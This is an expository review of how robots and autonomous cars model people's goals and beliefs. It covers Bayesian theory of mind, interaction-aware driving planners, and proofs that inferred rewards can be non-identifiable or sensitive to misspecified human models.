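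These tasks are very different from predicting a footstep, and a person could be poor at guessing a spouse's taste in films but good at seeing which door a stranger is heading for. Still, the results undermine the idea that a robot is accurate because it reads people as other people do. The instruction made participants less self-centred, but they relied instead on something no more accurate. A robot given a richer model of somebody's point of view could have the same problem if it gets no new information about that person.

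### Learning what somebody is mistaken about

A designer can make the model of a person more accurate by fitting it to what people do in tasks where their goals are already known. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) did this in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* for people who misunderstand how a device moves. Someone steering a robot arm may push the lever too far because she underestimates the arm's momentum. Software that assumes she understands the arm will infer that she wanted it to end up where it did.

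Their method uses the Boltzmann-rational formula with β fixed at 1, but it calculates the value of each action from the user's idea of the physics:

Q(s, a) = average of [R(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)], with s′ drawn from T

R is the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. V(s′) is the value of what can follow from s′, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. T usually stands for the rules that determine where each action leads, but here it stands for the rules the user believes in, which may differ from the real ones. The software takes a user's actions on tasks with known rewards and searches for the T that makes those actions most probable. It can then use T to infer where the user expected a command to take the device, and issue whichever command will actually take it there.

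Reddy and colleagues tested this with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. Each person played 45 rounds with help and 45 without, and the experimenters varied which came first. Unaided players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. A slower version of the game's physics best explained their play. Help significantly increased successful landings and significantly reduced crashes. On a seven-point scale, players' average agreement that the craft had carried out their intended actions was 2.75 without help and 5.25 with it.

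Unlike the food-truck experiments, this study modelled what people did. It supports the view that some apparently irrational behaviour is a sensible response to a false belief, but it is weaker evidence that the software found the players' actual beliefs, because nobody knows what those were. Help also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, and the study compared it only with no help, so slowing the craft down might by itself have achieved part of the benefit.

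The method depends on knowing people's goals while it learns their beliefs. Reddy and colleagues found that several sets of beliefs tend to explain the same actions equally well. With only one training task, everything a player did could be explained by a belief that every button would take her straight to the target. They reduced the problem by using several tasks and by favouring beliefs close to the real physics. In a simulated test, a method that learned rewards and beliefs together did much worse than theirs. They connect this result with a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that behaviour alone does not determine a person's goals. A rehabilitation clinic could set its patients known exercises to learn their beliefs, but a household robot would rarely get the chance to do this with a visitor.

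### False beliefs on a robot

In *Bayesian Theory of Mind for False Belief Understanding in Human-Robot Interaction*, Hellou, Vinanzi and Cangelosi (2023) put a version of the food-truck model on Pepper, a humanoid robot. They suggest that a robot that understands false beliefs could stop a patient from taking the wrong medicine. Their test resembled the story of Maxi's chocolate. One person, the searcher, puts a ball in one of two boxes, and another, the tricker, moves it to the other box, either while the searcher is out of the room or in front of him.

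They first ran 500 simulated sequences, each with eight visits to a box. When the searcher held a false belief half the time, the model inferred one about half the time, but these matching rates don't show that it did so in the right cases. The simulated searcher also chose boxes the way the model assumes, so this tested only the calculation. When the searcher was away from the boxes, the model was worse at inferring whether he wanted the ball. In sequences where he wanted it half the time, the model inferred that he did less than 40% of the time. A robot trying to prevent an accident would need the answer at that stage, before he had reached anything.

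Two actors then played out both stories in front of Pepper. When the searcher had been away during the switch and came back to the empty box, the robot pointed him to the full one. When he had stayed and then went to the empty box, it concluded that he was not interested in the ball. The robot told the two cases apart by counting the people in view. If a searcher stayed in the room but was reading his phone during the switch, the robot would assume he knew about it. It would then take his mistake for a lack of interest and, if the boxes held medicines, let him take the wrong one.

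Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues (2025), in *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?*, extended the model to longer tasks and tested it with users. The number of possible beliefs grows quickly as a task gets longer, so they split each task into smaller jobs, such as collecting an item and delivering it, and had the robot learn each one separately. They call the result a hierarchical Bayesian theory of mind. In an online study, 110 people each watched a simulated robot tidy away a ball and a teddy bear. Participants first saw where the toys were. The experimenters then covered the room in simulated fog, with the toys swapped, and the robot asked whether to start with the object on the left or the right.

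There were four versions of the robot. The first considered the participant's wishes and beliefs, so it reported the swap and asked whether to carry on or go to the other toy. The second considered only beliefs, and reported the swap without asking. The third followed the participant's choice of side but did not mention the swap, and the fourth ignored both wishes and beliefs. Participants rated how well they understood the robot and could predict it, how much it seemed to understand them, and how much they trusted it.

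The two robots that reported the swap scored higher for transparency than the two that did not. The robot that used both wishes and beliefs did not score significantly higher than the one that used beliefs alone for transparency or for seeming to have a theory of mind. People trusted the beliefs-only robot most, although its lead was significant only over the robot that used neither wishes nor beliefs. Angelopoulos and colleagues accept that the results did not confirm their prediction that the most transparent robot would also be the most trusted. They add that people might respond differently to a robot in the same room.

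None of these ratings measures whether the robot inferred anyone's beliefs correctly. The experimenters had arranged for every participant to be wrong about the toys, and the participants said outright what they wanted. The better-rated robots also gave people useful information that the other robots did not. A robot with no model of anyone's mind could have given them the same information by announcing whatever it found out of place.

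## Compare the goal-based model with a predictor that assumes no goals

A robot can also predict people without assuming that they want anything. With thousands of recordings of people walking down the corridor with the two doors, a designer could train a neural network to predict somebody's next few steps from the last few, without listing goals or choosing β. The designer could also skip prediction and let the robot learn its own policy by trial and error, keeping whatever earns a high score. That robot may end up giving way to people at doors, but no part of it would represent a person.

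Dragan's *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction* treats the choice between a goal-based model and a network as a choice of inductive bias, meaning the assumptions a learner brings to its data. Real people follow only a small share of all possible policies. Assuming that people pursue goals leaves the robot with fewer policies to consider, so it needs fewer examples. But if people behave in a way the assumption rules out, no amount of data will correct the model. A network can fit almost any behaviour, but it needs more examples, and they have to cover the situations the robot will meet.

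### Planning around a driver's reactions

The choice matters most when people react to the robot. Autonomous cars have traditionally treated other drivers as moving obstacles, predicting their paths and staying out of the way. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, call this physically safe but defensive and opaque. An earlier paper from the same group, *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016), proposed that a car should take into account how its own movements change what drivers do. The car learns a driver's reward function from recorded driving, predicts the driver's response to each plan it could follow, and picks the plan that works out best for itself:

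u_H*(u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x₀, u_R, u_H)

u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(x₀, u_R, u_H*(u_R))

Here x₀ is the starting situation, u_R and u_H are the car's and the driver's sequences of actions, and R_R and R_H are their total rewards over a short period. The car carries out the first step of its plan and then plans again.

To improve a plan, the car calculates how a small change would affect its reward. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, gives the formula:

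dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H) × (∂u_H*/∂u_R)

The first term is the direct effect of the change, and the second is its effect through the driver. The factor ∂u_H*/∂u_R measures how far the driver's best response shifts when the car's plan does, and it follows from the driver's reward function:

∂u_H*/∂u_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ × ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

Suppose a driver's reward is −(v − 30 + 2c)², where v is her speed in metres per second and c is how many metres another car has moved into her lane. Her best speed is 30 − 2c, so she slows by 2 metres per second for every metre the other car moves over. If that car needs to get in front of her, it can open a gap by edging across.

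Sadigh tested this with ten licensed drivers, who used a steering wheel and pedals in a simple simulator. When the car was rewarded partly for slowing them down, it merged in front of them and they drove significantly slower. It also got drivers to change lanes by blocking the other two lanes, and to go first at a junction by backing up slightly. The drivers reacted in the intended direction, but not exactly as the model predicted. Sadigh acknowledges that the work covered only one human driver at a time and would need more emphasis on safety before being used on the road.

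The method also assumes that the driver knows the car's plan. Sadigh started from a weaker assumption, that a driver guesses what the car will do next from what it has done so far. She then set that guess equal to the car's true plan, on the grounds that people can extrapolate well over such a short period. This is reasonable once the car is visibly drifting across. If the car has not yet started to drift, the driver has nothing to react to, but the model may still predict that the driver will start braking. The car may then plan around a gap that is not there.

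### A merge with two trucks ahead

Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, used this model to compare the three approaches to human-robot interaction (HRI). On their simulated three-lane road, the robot car starts in the middle lane, ahead of a human-driven car in the middle or left lane. Two trucks further ahead block the middle and right lanes, so the robot has to move left. It gets the most reward by merging in front of the human driver, who will slow down to make room, and loses progress if it waits for the driver to pass.

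The "human" was a program that planned five steps ahead, using a reward function with terms for making progress, keeping to its lane, staying on the road, driving smoothly and keeping away from other cars. It also received the robot's plan. In the first experiment, the goal-based learner assumed a driver of exactly this kind, so it only had to learn how much weight the driver gave each term. Swamy and colleagues chose this as the best case for theory of mind.

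They first trained the goal-based model and the networks on a human driving alone. The learners then received different data:

| Learner | Further data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-based model | A human reacting to a robot driving nearby at constant speed | Merged in front from the start, then improved |
| Network, recorded data | The same | Waited for the human to pass and did not improve |
| Network, own driving | The robot's own encounters with the human | Did not improve |
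| Network, ideal driving | Its own encounters, plus runs by a robot that already knew the true human model | Improved, but needed about ten times as much data |
| No model of the human | Trial and error | Far worse, with several orders of magnitude more data |

Swamy and colleagues describe the results for the network with ideal driving data inconsistently. They write in the main text that it matched the goal-based model, but in a figure caption that on average it still let the human pass first. They also note that the learner with no model of the human was at a disadvantage because it was not given the physics of the cars, which the others used to plan.

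### Why the network never tried to merge

A network trained only on data of somebody driving alone has no evidence that other cars affect that person, so its estimate of ∂u_H*/∂u_R in the formula above is close to zero. The planner therefore predicts that the human will not react if the robot moves over, so it calculates no benefit from doing so and waits.

Training on recordings of a robot passing at constant speed did not help, because they showed only mild reactions and the network could not extrapolate from those to a driver braking for a merge. Training on the robot's own driving did not help either. The robot always waited, so it collected more examples of humans driving past and none of a human making room, which reinforced its mistake.

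The goal-based model avoided this because its designers had built in the assumption that drivers dislike being close to other cars. Even after training on solo driving, the model gave that dislike some weight, which was enough to predict that a driver would slow down. This was partly luck. Swamy and colleagues point out that with a different starting point and data that contained no reactions, the goal-based model would have got stuck in the same way.

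They suggest that either better exploration or recordings of people merging around each other could fix the network. Recordings seem much safer, because a robot exploring on a real road has to cut in front of people to find out whether they brake.

### Drivers who break the model's assumptions

Swamy and colleagues then changed the simulated human in eight ways to test how the goal-based model performed under misspecification, a mismatch between the model of a person and that person's behaviour.

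Three changes affected how the driver planned. One driver had blind spots, although the model assumed all-round vision. Another looked only one step ahead. A third ignored the robot's plan and swerved out of a lane as soon as the robot angled slightly towards it.

Another three drivers had different preferences or limits. One cared more about cars in front and behind than cars alongside, one could accelerate and turn only half as hard, and one disliked having a car in a blind spot. The panicking driver had the same weaker controls and stopped abruptly whenever another car was less than two car lengths behind. The last driver was aggressive and tried to get in front of the robot instead of avoiding it. Swamy and colleagues designed this behaviour to be dangerous for a robot that expects people to give way.

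The goal-based model did better at first with every driver. Given enough data, the network matched it for most drivers but never surpassed it. The goal-based model also tended to do better when Swamy and colleagues trained both models on the original driver and tested them on the altered ones.

Some of that robustness comes from the task. The panicking, short-sighted and weak-control drivers were all slower than the original, so the robot could merge in front of them more easily and earned more reward than with the original driver. But a driver who brakes readily is dangerous to follow closely, so the models could have ranked differently if the robot had started behind.

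### Right for the wrong reason

With the aggressive driver, the robot earned more reward using the goal-based model than using the network, even though the model wrongly predicted that this driver would slow down for the robot. Swamy and colleagues traced this to the robot's planner, which looked only a short way ahead.

Two errors, short-sighted planning and a wrong prediction, can cancel out, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose merging in front of the aggressive driver scores −1 over the next few seconds, because the cars come close, and waiting scores 0. Over the whole trip, merging scores 5 and waiting scores 2. A short-sighted planner with accurate predictions will wait. If the model wrongly predicts that the driver will slow down, merging seems to score 1 over the next few seconds, so the robot merges and scores 5 over the whole trip instead of 2.

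Good task performance therefore doesn't show that the model of the person is right. The robot's merge worked even though the driver was less accommodating than it predicted. How well the merge scores also depends on how the designer weighs progress against closeness. If contact counted as 10,000 times as bad as a delay, as in the earlier kitchen example, squeezing in front of a driver who won't brake could be the worst option.

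The benefit could also disappear if another part of the system improves. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) adds a second planner that works out the long-term outcome of an encounter. With such a planner, accurate predictions could also lead to the advantageous merge, and the goal-based model's error would no longer help.

In some tasks, the accuracy of the predictions hardly affects the robot's plan. Swamy and colleagues first tried a task in which the robot came up behind a human driver to make them move out of the way. Most wrong predictions still led to the right plan, and random predictions would have been as useful as accurate ones. A driver model that predicted at random could therefore pass if it were tested only on that task.

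It is safer to check the predictions separately. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) did this in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, testing a copy of the driver model from the 2016 work against recordings of real highway traffic. They first checked whether the model predicted the manoeuvre the human chose, such as changing lanes or following the car ahead, and then whether the predicted manoeuvre was carried out in a similar way. The manoeuvre was correct in only 40% of predictions, and the way it was carried out did not match human driving either.

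Siebinga and colleagues warn against relying on the average distance between predicted and real paths, because a predicted path can be close to the real one and still pass through the car in the next lane. They also accept that a controller may be safe despite poor predictions if it tolerates their errors, but they did not test whether any particular car would be safe.

Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that all their humans were simulated, that the alterations may not resemble the ways real drivers differ from the model, and that they tested only one task with one version of theory of mind. They expect that a network with enough of the right data would usually outperform the goal-based model. Their results are good evidence that a network can fail to learn its influence on people, but they provide little evidence about how often a goal-based model is right about a real driver.

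### What the driver expects the car to do

Real drivers cannot read a car's plan, so the car could try to estimate what they expect it to do. Researchers call this second-order theory of mind, because the robot models a person's model of the robot. If a car about to merge estimates that the driver beside it expects it to stay in lane, it can wait or signal first.

*Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate How Humans Predict a Robot will Behave* (Parekh, Bramblett and colleagues, 2025) presents a method based on the idea that people predict broad patterns, such as "it's merging", rather than exact steering angles. Its network compresses each encounter into one of a small number of codes before predicting the robot's next actions. If a code has d positions and each can take L values, there are Lᵈ possible codes, so three positions with two values each allow only eight. Because there are so few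 codes, each tends to stand for a recognisable behaviour, such as merging left.

In an online study, 22 people watched short clips of two simulated agents and predicted the robot's next three moves. The method's predictions were significantly closer to theirs than those of a similar network that wasn't restricted to a few codes, both on a highway and in an obstacle course. However, the method associated one code in the obstacle course with the robot heading for the bottom-right goal, while participants sometimes expected the bottom-left one.

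This supports the idea that people's expectations are coarse. But the participants were spectators with nothing at stake, and Parekh and colleagues did not test whether a car that used these estimates would have fewer accidents. They also did not compare their method with the simpler assumption that people know the robot's plan.

People's expectations also change with experience. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) had people share simulated roads with a car that used the 2016 approach to slow them down. Each person met the car 36 times, 12 each on a highway, at a junction and at a roundabout. The 45 online participants chose whether to yield or pass, and by the end they passed significantly more often, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded to begin with. Ten others drove with a steering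 wheel and pedals, and they got significantly further along the road in their last encounters than in their first. They had practised beforehand until they were skilled, so getting used to the controls probably doesn't fully explain the change.

The car's own behaviour had made its model of the drivers wrong. If a merge is safe only because the driver will brake, it becomes more dangerous as drivers learn not to brake. Sagheb and colleagues propose that the robot also model how people adapt. In two further studies, with 11 and 20 participants, the robot's influence lasted longer when it did this.

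### Which approach leads on real people

The leading traffic predictors are now neural networks trained on large collections of recorded driving. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 8 cm separates the top 20 entries on one leaderboard. Some of these networks do use goals. MotionTransformer, one of the three designs tested in the paper, estimates roughly where a road user is heading and refines the path from there. It learns to do this from recordings, without assuming that people are efficient.

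Bouzidi and colleagues connected these predictors to planners and had the combined systems drive through scenes from real traffic. More accurate predictions did not always lead to better driving, and in some cases a network with up to 86% fewer parameters did as well or better. Driving quality also depended on whether predictions stayed consistent from one moment to the next and whether they suited the planner.

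The other road users in this test repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did. This made the comparison fair, but it also meant that other drivers could not brake to let the car in. The test therefore could not show whether the networks had learned how a car influences people, which is where Swamy and colleagues' network failed.

Outside driving, *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) compared both approaches on real people carrying out tasks in a simple simulated world. Its method, ROTE, represents a person's behaviour as a short computer program. ROTE predicted people's actions better than a network trained to imitate behaviour and a goal-based method that used a language model to suggest goals and beliefs. It was about as accurate as human observers. A program can describe a routine, such as patrolling a room, without treating every step as a choice of the best action. This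 may suit much of what people do at home.

Self-play has greatly improved learning without any model of other people since 2019. In self-play, copies of a driving policy learn by driving among each other in simulation. *SPACeR* (2025) notes that these policies may still behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with humans. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues reduced this problem by adding just 30 minutes of human driving to the training. Their policies coordinated with recorded human drivers they had not seen before, though once again those drivers could not react.

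*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) shows what can go wrong without human data. Its policies, which the team hopes to deploy in the Estonian city of Tartu, completed purpose-built junction scenarios without collisions, but in wider tests they ignored stop signs and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. This over-reliance is a natural mistake for a policy trained only with copies of itself, and it carries the same danger as merging in front of somebody who won't brake. It is also harder to catch in advance, because the policy makes no explicit prediction of the other driver that engineers could compare with recordings of real people, as Siebinga and colleagues did with their model.

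## Check how wrong the inferred goal can be

Engineers can't check an inferred goal against a recording, as they can a predicted movement, so a designer whose robot relies on one has to work out how wrong it could be. The goal may be wrong because several goals fit the same behaviour (a problem of identifiability) or because the model of the person is wrong (misspecification). Most of the theory comes from inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that infers reward functions from behaviour.

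### Any behaviour fits any goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that every policy is compatible with every reward function. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The pair (p, R) explains a policy π if the planner turns R into π:

p(R) = π.

To prove the result, we can take any policy and any reward function, and define a planner that returns that policy whatever reward function it is given. This planner and the chosen reward function together explain the policy.

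That planner looks like a cheat, but nothing in the person's behaviour rules it out. Suppose a woman crosses the kitchen to the kettle, and at every point she could step towards it or away from it. All five of these explanations predict the steps she takes:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Tea | She takes the action that serves her wants best |
| To avoid tea | She takes the action that serves her wants worst |
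| To take exactly these steps, with no interest in tea | She takes the action that pays most straight away |
| To avoid taking exactly these steps | She takes the action that pays least straight away |
| Nothing | She takes these steps whatever she wants |

Most people would give the first explanation. The second reverses both her wants and her way of choosing, and the two reversals cancel out. Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three degenerate pairs, because anyone can construct them from the policy without learning anything about the person. A helpful robot would put out a cup if it accepted the first explanation and hide the kettle if it accepted the second.

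Watching her for longer does not show which explanation is right. Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless, since doubling every score leaves a person's preferences unchanged. Other ambiguity disappears when the observer sees someone pursue her goals efficiently in enough different places. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review covering economics and machine learning, cites a proof that sufficiently varied environments can make an inferred reward function usable in a new one, even if the observer can't determine it fully. But somebody who always does the worst thing for her own wants will do so in every kitchen, so watching her in more kitchens does not rule out the second explanation.

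The same action can also fit different combinations of wants and beliefs. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Bob can beat it only with two particular cards, but he has been playing confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and think, from the odds, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the cards. A robot looking for dangerous false beliefs faces the same difficulty, because it can't tell that a person is making a mistake without some idea of what they are trying to do.

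### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Preferring simpler explanations does little to help choose between "she wants tea" and "she hates tea and always chooses badly". The first sounds much simpler, but the two are almost equally simple by Armstrong and Mindermann's measure, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything the woman does is 1,000 lines long. Any explanation that predicts all her behaviour must be at least about that long, because running its planner on its reward function reproduces the behaviour. The explanation that she wants nothing is perhaps two lines longer than that program, so it is close to the shortest possible. Turning "wants tea and chooses well" into "hates tea and chooses badly" takes only two minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that counting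 running time as well as length does not solve the problem.

They also argue that the sensible explanation is longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify exactly how and when the person is irrational. For example, it has to include the fact that irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for things, and that the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This argument is a conjecture, and it is open to doubt. Physicists also divide what they observe into laws and starting conditions, though they could instead call the whole history of the universe a law. Physicists still trust simplicity, because the true laws and starting conditions may be the shortest way to describe that history. If brains really contain something like wants and a planner, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might contain them too. Even then, the reversed explanation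 would be only two minus signs longer, so simplicity would give little reason to reject it.

### The cost of acting on the wrong goal

Regret is the reward a robot loses by failing to do what is best for the person:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

Here π is the robot's policy and R is the person's true reward function. V(π, R) is the expected total reward that π produces for her, and V*(R) is the most that any policy could produce. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, without assumptions about the person, for every policy there is some reward function that makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible.

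Suppose the robot can make tea, do nothing or throw the kettle away. If the woman wants tea, these actions are worth 10, 0 and −10 to her. If she wants to avoid tea, they are worth −10, 0 and 10. Making tea has a regret of 0 in the first case and 20 in the second, while throwing the kettle away has a regret of 20 in the first and 0 in the second. Doing nothing has a regret of 10 in both cases, half the highest regret of either other action.

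No policy can guarantee a regret below half the gap between the best and worst policies for R, because its regrets under R and under the opposite, −R, always add up to that gap. In the kitchen the gap is 20, so at least one of the two regrets must be 10 or more.

This bound covers the worst case and doesn't indicate how likely that case is. Hardly anyone would seriously consider that the woman walking to the kettle hates tea. The theorem shows that people's confidence about this must rest partly on something other than her behaviour.

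### What the robot has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann call what is missing a normative assumption, one about what counts as reasonable behaviour or which wants are likely. People must share such assumptions, since they often agree about each other's wants and mistakes. The naive theory of rational action is one of them, and an observer who relies on it can reject the explanation that the woman always chooses badly.

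That assumption rules out the absurd explanations but still allows many ordinary errors, such as overestimating how much a woman likes fresh coffee when she makes it out of habit.

The theorem also does not prevent a robot from predicting movement, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy and can predict every action perfectly. All five explanations in the table give the same next step, so a robot that only has to stay out of the woman's way doesn't need to choose between them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) makes a related distinction. Inferred rewards need not match a person's real intentions if engineers only want to imitate the person's behaviour, but they must match if the aim is to find out what the person wants.

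A real robot observes only a small part of anyone's policy, so it needs assumptions to predict the rest. Engineers can at least check those predictions against recordings.

A robot can also infer the wrong goal when it influences the person it is watching. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a person's policy includes what she does when somebody manipulates or coerces her. A car that edges across to slow a driver down could treat her braking as evidence that she wanted to go slower, because her behaviour fits that explanation just as well as the true one, that the car forced her to brake.

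### Learning people's biases from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) tries to learn the planner instead of assuming one. In its example, a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A robot that assumes she is roughly rational can't tell whether she underestimated the work or wanted to finish late. If it assumes the wrong bias, it may infer that she enjoys working through the night and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

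The theorem meant that the researchers needed some assumptions, so they looked for weak ones. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and also either that her planning is close to optimal or that the robot knows what she wants in some of the tasks. They used a neural network to model her planning. The software adjusted the network until it reproduced the person's choices, and adjusted the reward function in the same way.

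The test used simulated people moving around small grids with rewards in seven squares. Some were efficient, and others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged their chance of slipping. Each type also had a noisy version, making twelve types in all. Shah and colleagues measured how much of the available reward a robot would earn by planning with the inferred reward function, and how often each method correctly predicted a person's next action on a new grid.

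| Method | Share of available reward, average of all twelve | Correct predictions for the efficient person |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assume the person is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

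The last row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Without the initial push towards optimality, the software's inferences about what the efficient person wanted were almost worthless. It still predicted her actions better than any other method in the table, so a designer who tested only predictions would have picked it.

Shah and colleagues were cautious about the methods that worked. With an exact planner instead of the network, the robot earned 98.1% of the available reward from the efficient person, against about 86% to 87% for the two learning methods. They concluded that the loss from using a network outweighed the benefit of learning biases. That seems too pessimistic, because the exact planner averaged only 71.9% over all twelve people and did very badly with some of the noisy ones. A stronger reason for caution is that the people in the study were all simulated and each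 had the same bias in every task, while Shah and colleagues accept that real people's biases probably differ between kinds of task.

### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

A sensible assumption about how people plan will still be wrong in its details, and a good fit to the data may hide this. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a close relative of the Boltzmann-rational model can explain any policy that gives every action some chance. If people do not choose that way, the model still produces a reward function, but it may not be theirs.

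Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* whether a small error in the human model leads to a small error in the inferred reward. They proved two theorems that seem to conflict.

The first applies when actions vary continuously, like the position of a dial. For any model and any set of observations, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by as little as you like, but for whom the robot infers a reward function with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

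Suppose people can set a heating dial anywhere from 0 to 1. The robot sees one setting, at 1, and infers that the person likes a hot room. Real people behave just as the robot expects, except that those who like a cold room are much more likely than it expects to choose a setting in a tiny range next to 1. The range is so narrow that they still hardly ever choose it, so the robot's model of people is almost perfect. But the one setting the robot saw is in that range, and the person wants a cold room.

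Hong and colleagues regard this as unlikely in practice because the quirk has to sit exactly where the robot happened to look. Their second theorem rules out such quirks and gives a limit:

average of (θ̃ − θ*)² ≤ (2 / c) × D

θ* stands for the numbers that define the true reward function, and θ̃ for the numbers the robot infers. D measures how far the person's behaviour differs from the model, averaged over the situations she meets, and is 0 when they match. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity.

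Log-concavity means that as the reward changes, the logarithm of an action's probability follows a curve with a single peak. In Hong and colleagues' example, making chocolate ice cream more rewarding should never make somebody who already prefers it switch to vanilla. "Strong" means that the curve bends by at least a certain amount, c, everywhere.

With plenty of data and a nearly correct model, the true reward function fits the person's behaviour almost as well as the best-fitting one, with a shortfall of at most D. Because of the bend, a reward function at a distance d from the best-fitting one must fit worse by at least (c / 2) × d². The distance between the true reward function and the best-fitting one is therefore at most √(2D / c).

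The limit is only useful if c is large enough. If D is 0.01 and c is 0.5, the squared error averages at most 0.04, which corresponds to an error of about 0.2. If c is 0.005, the limit on the squared error rises to 4, which is no help when the reward parameter lies between 0 and 1. Because the limit applies to the squared error, halving the error it allows requires cutting D to a quarter of its value.

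Log-concavity can also fail in very simple tasks. In an example from Hong and colleagues, set on a grid of nine squares, moving up is best when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between. As the parameter rises, a person therefore stops moving up and later starts again. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone relying on the limit when the condition fails could make a catastrophically bad inference without knowing it.

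### What happened in the experiments

Hong and colleagues first tested the second theorem on three small grids. A simulated person could go past lava to reach a goal of unknown value, or take a nearer reward worth 1. Her moves went astray 30% of the time. In one set of tests she underestimated that risk, and in another she cared too little about later rewards. The robot's model left out both biases. In both sets, a small difference between the person's behaviour and the model produced a small error in the goal's inferred value.

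They also derived limits on D for these two biases, but those limits are too loose to reassure anyone. For a false belief about how moves turn out, the formula is

D ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (error in the belief) / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount on later rewards. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and the discount of 0.98 used on the grids, an error of 0.01 in the belief gives a limit of 750. That guarantees nothing useful about the person's behaviour, so the encouraging evidence comes from the experiments and not from this formula.

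Hong and colleagues next tested inference in Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Reddy and colleagues had used to study false beliefs about physics. The robot had to infer where a simulated player was trying to land. Some players were given a false idea of the thrusters' power, and others had their training stopped partway to imitate people who are still learning. Inference again got steadily worse as behaviour moved away from the model. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for modelling human error assume that a person's policy stays the same while the robot watches, so learners deserve more attention than they usually get.

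The last experiment used recordings of ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained one network to imitate all ten and treated it as the true human. They then moved the robot's model of the human step by step from near-optimal play towards that network, and the error in the inferred landing place fell as the model improved.

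This is the best evidence here that better models of people lead to better inferences, but the test was easy. The robot had to infer only one number, and each improved model was a blend of the old model and the correct one. Researchers modelling real people don't have the correct model to blend in, and they may fix one bias while getting another wrong.

### A harsher way of measuring the error

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) object to Hong and colleagues' use of squared distance to measure error. Doubling every score moves a reward function a long way by this measure but doesn't change the person's preferences. Two reward functions with tiny scores can also be very close together and still rank everything in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is 0 when two reward functions rank all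 policies in the same order and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders.

By this measure, they proved that a small error in predicted behaviour, however small, does not guarantee a small error in the inferred reward. This holds for the Boltzmann-rational model and for any other in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward. For example, suppose one woman values tea at 0.01 points more than coffee and another values coffee at 0.01 points more than tea. At β = 1, the first chooses tea 50.25% of the time and the second 49.75%, so an error of half a percentage point in predicted behaviour is enough to infer the opposite preference.

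That error would do little harm, because neither woman cares much which drink she gets. The measure doesn't account for how strongly people care, so the measured error can be at its maximum when the mistake hardly matters.

Skalse and Abate's results on the discount rate are more worrying. If a robot assumes that a person discounts later rewards at a slightly different rate from her real one, the error in the inferred goal is not guaranteed to stay below 0.5, which they consider very large. The same is true if the robot is slightly wrong about where her actions lead.

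Suppose a woman discounts each later step by a factor of 0.99. She gets 990 points for sitting on a certain stool and loses 1,000 for getting up one step later. When she sits down, the later loss is worth 990 to her, so the two cancel out and she behaves exactly like somebody who doesn't care about the stool. A robot that assumes a factor of 0.98 values the loss at 980 and calculates a net gain of 10 points each time she sits and gets up. If tea is worth 1 point, a robot that knew her scores but used the wrong factor would ignore tea and keep getting her to sit down and stand up. Because the two kinds of person behave identically, the robot will infer the same wants for both, and by its own calculations it must be badly wrong about at least one of them.

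Nobody has preferences like that, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that one contrived counterexample is enough to break their guarantee. Excluding strange reward functions might restore the guarantee, provided the designer doesn't exclude the true one by mistake. A robot that chooses between two doors is therefore much less exposed to this problem than one that may assign any score to any event.

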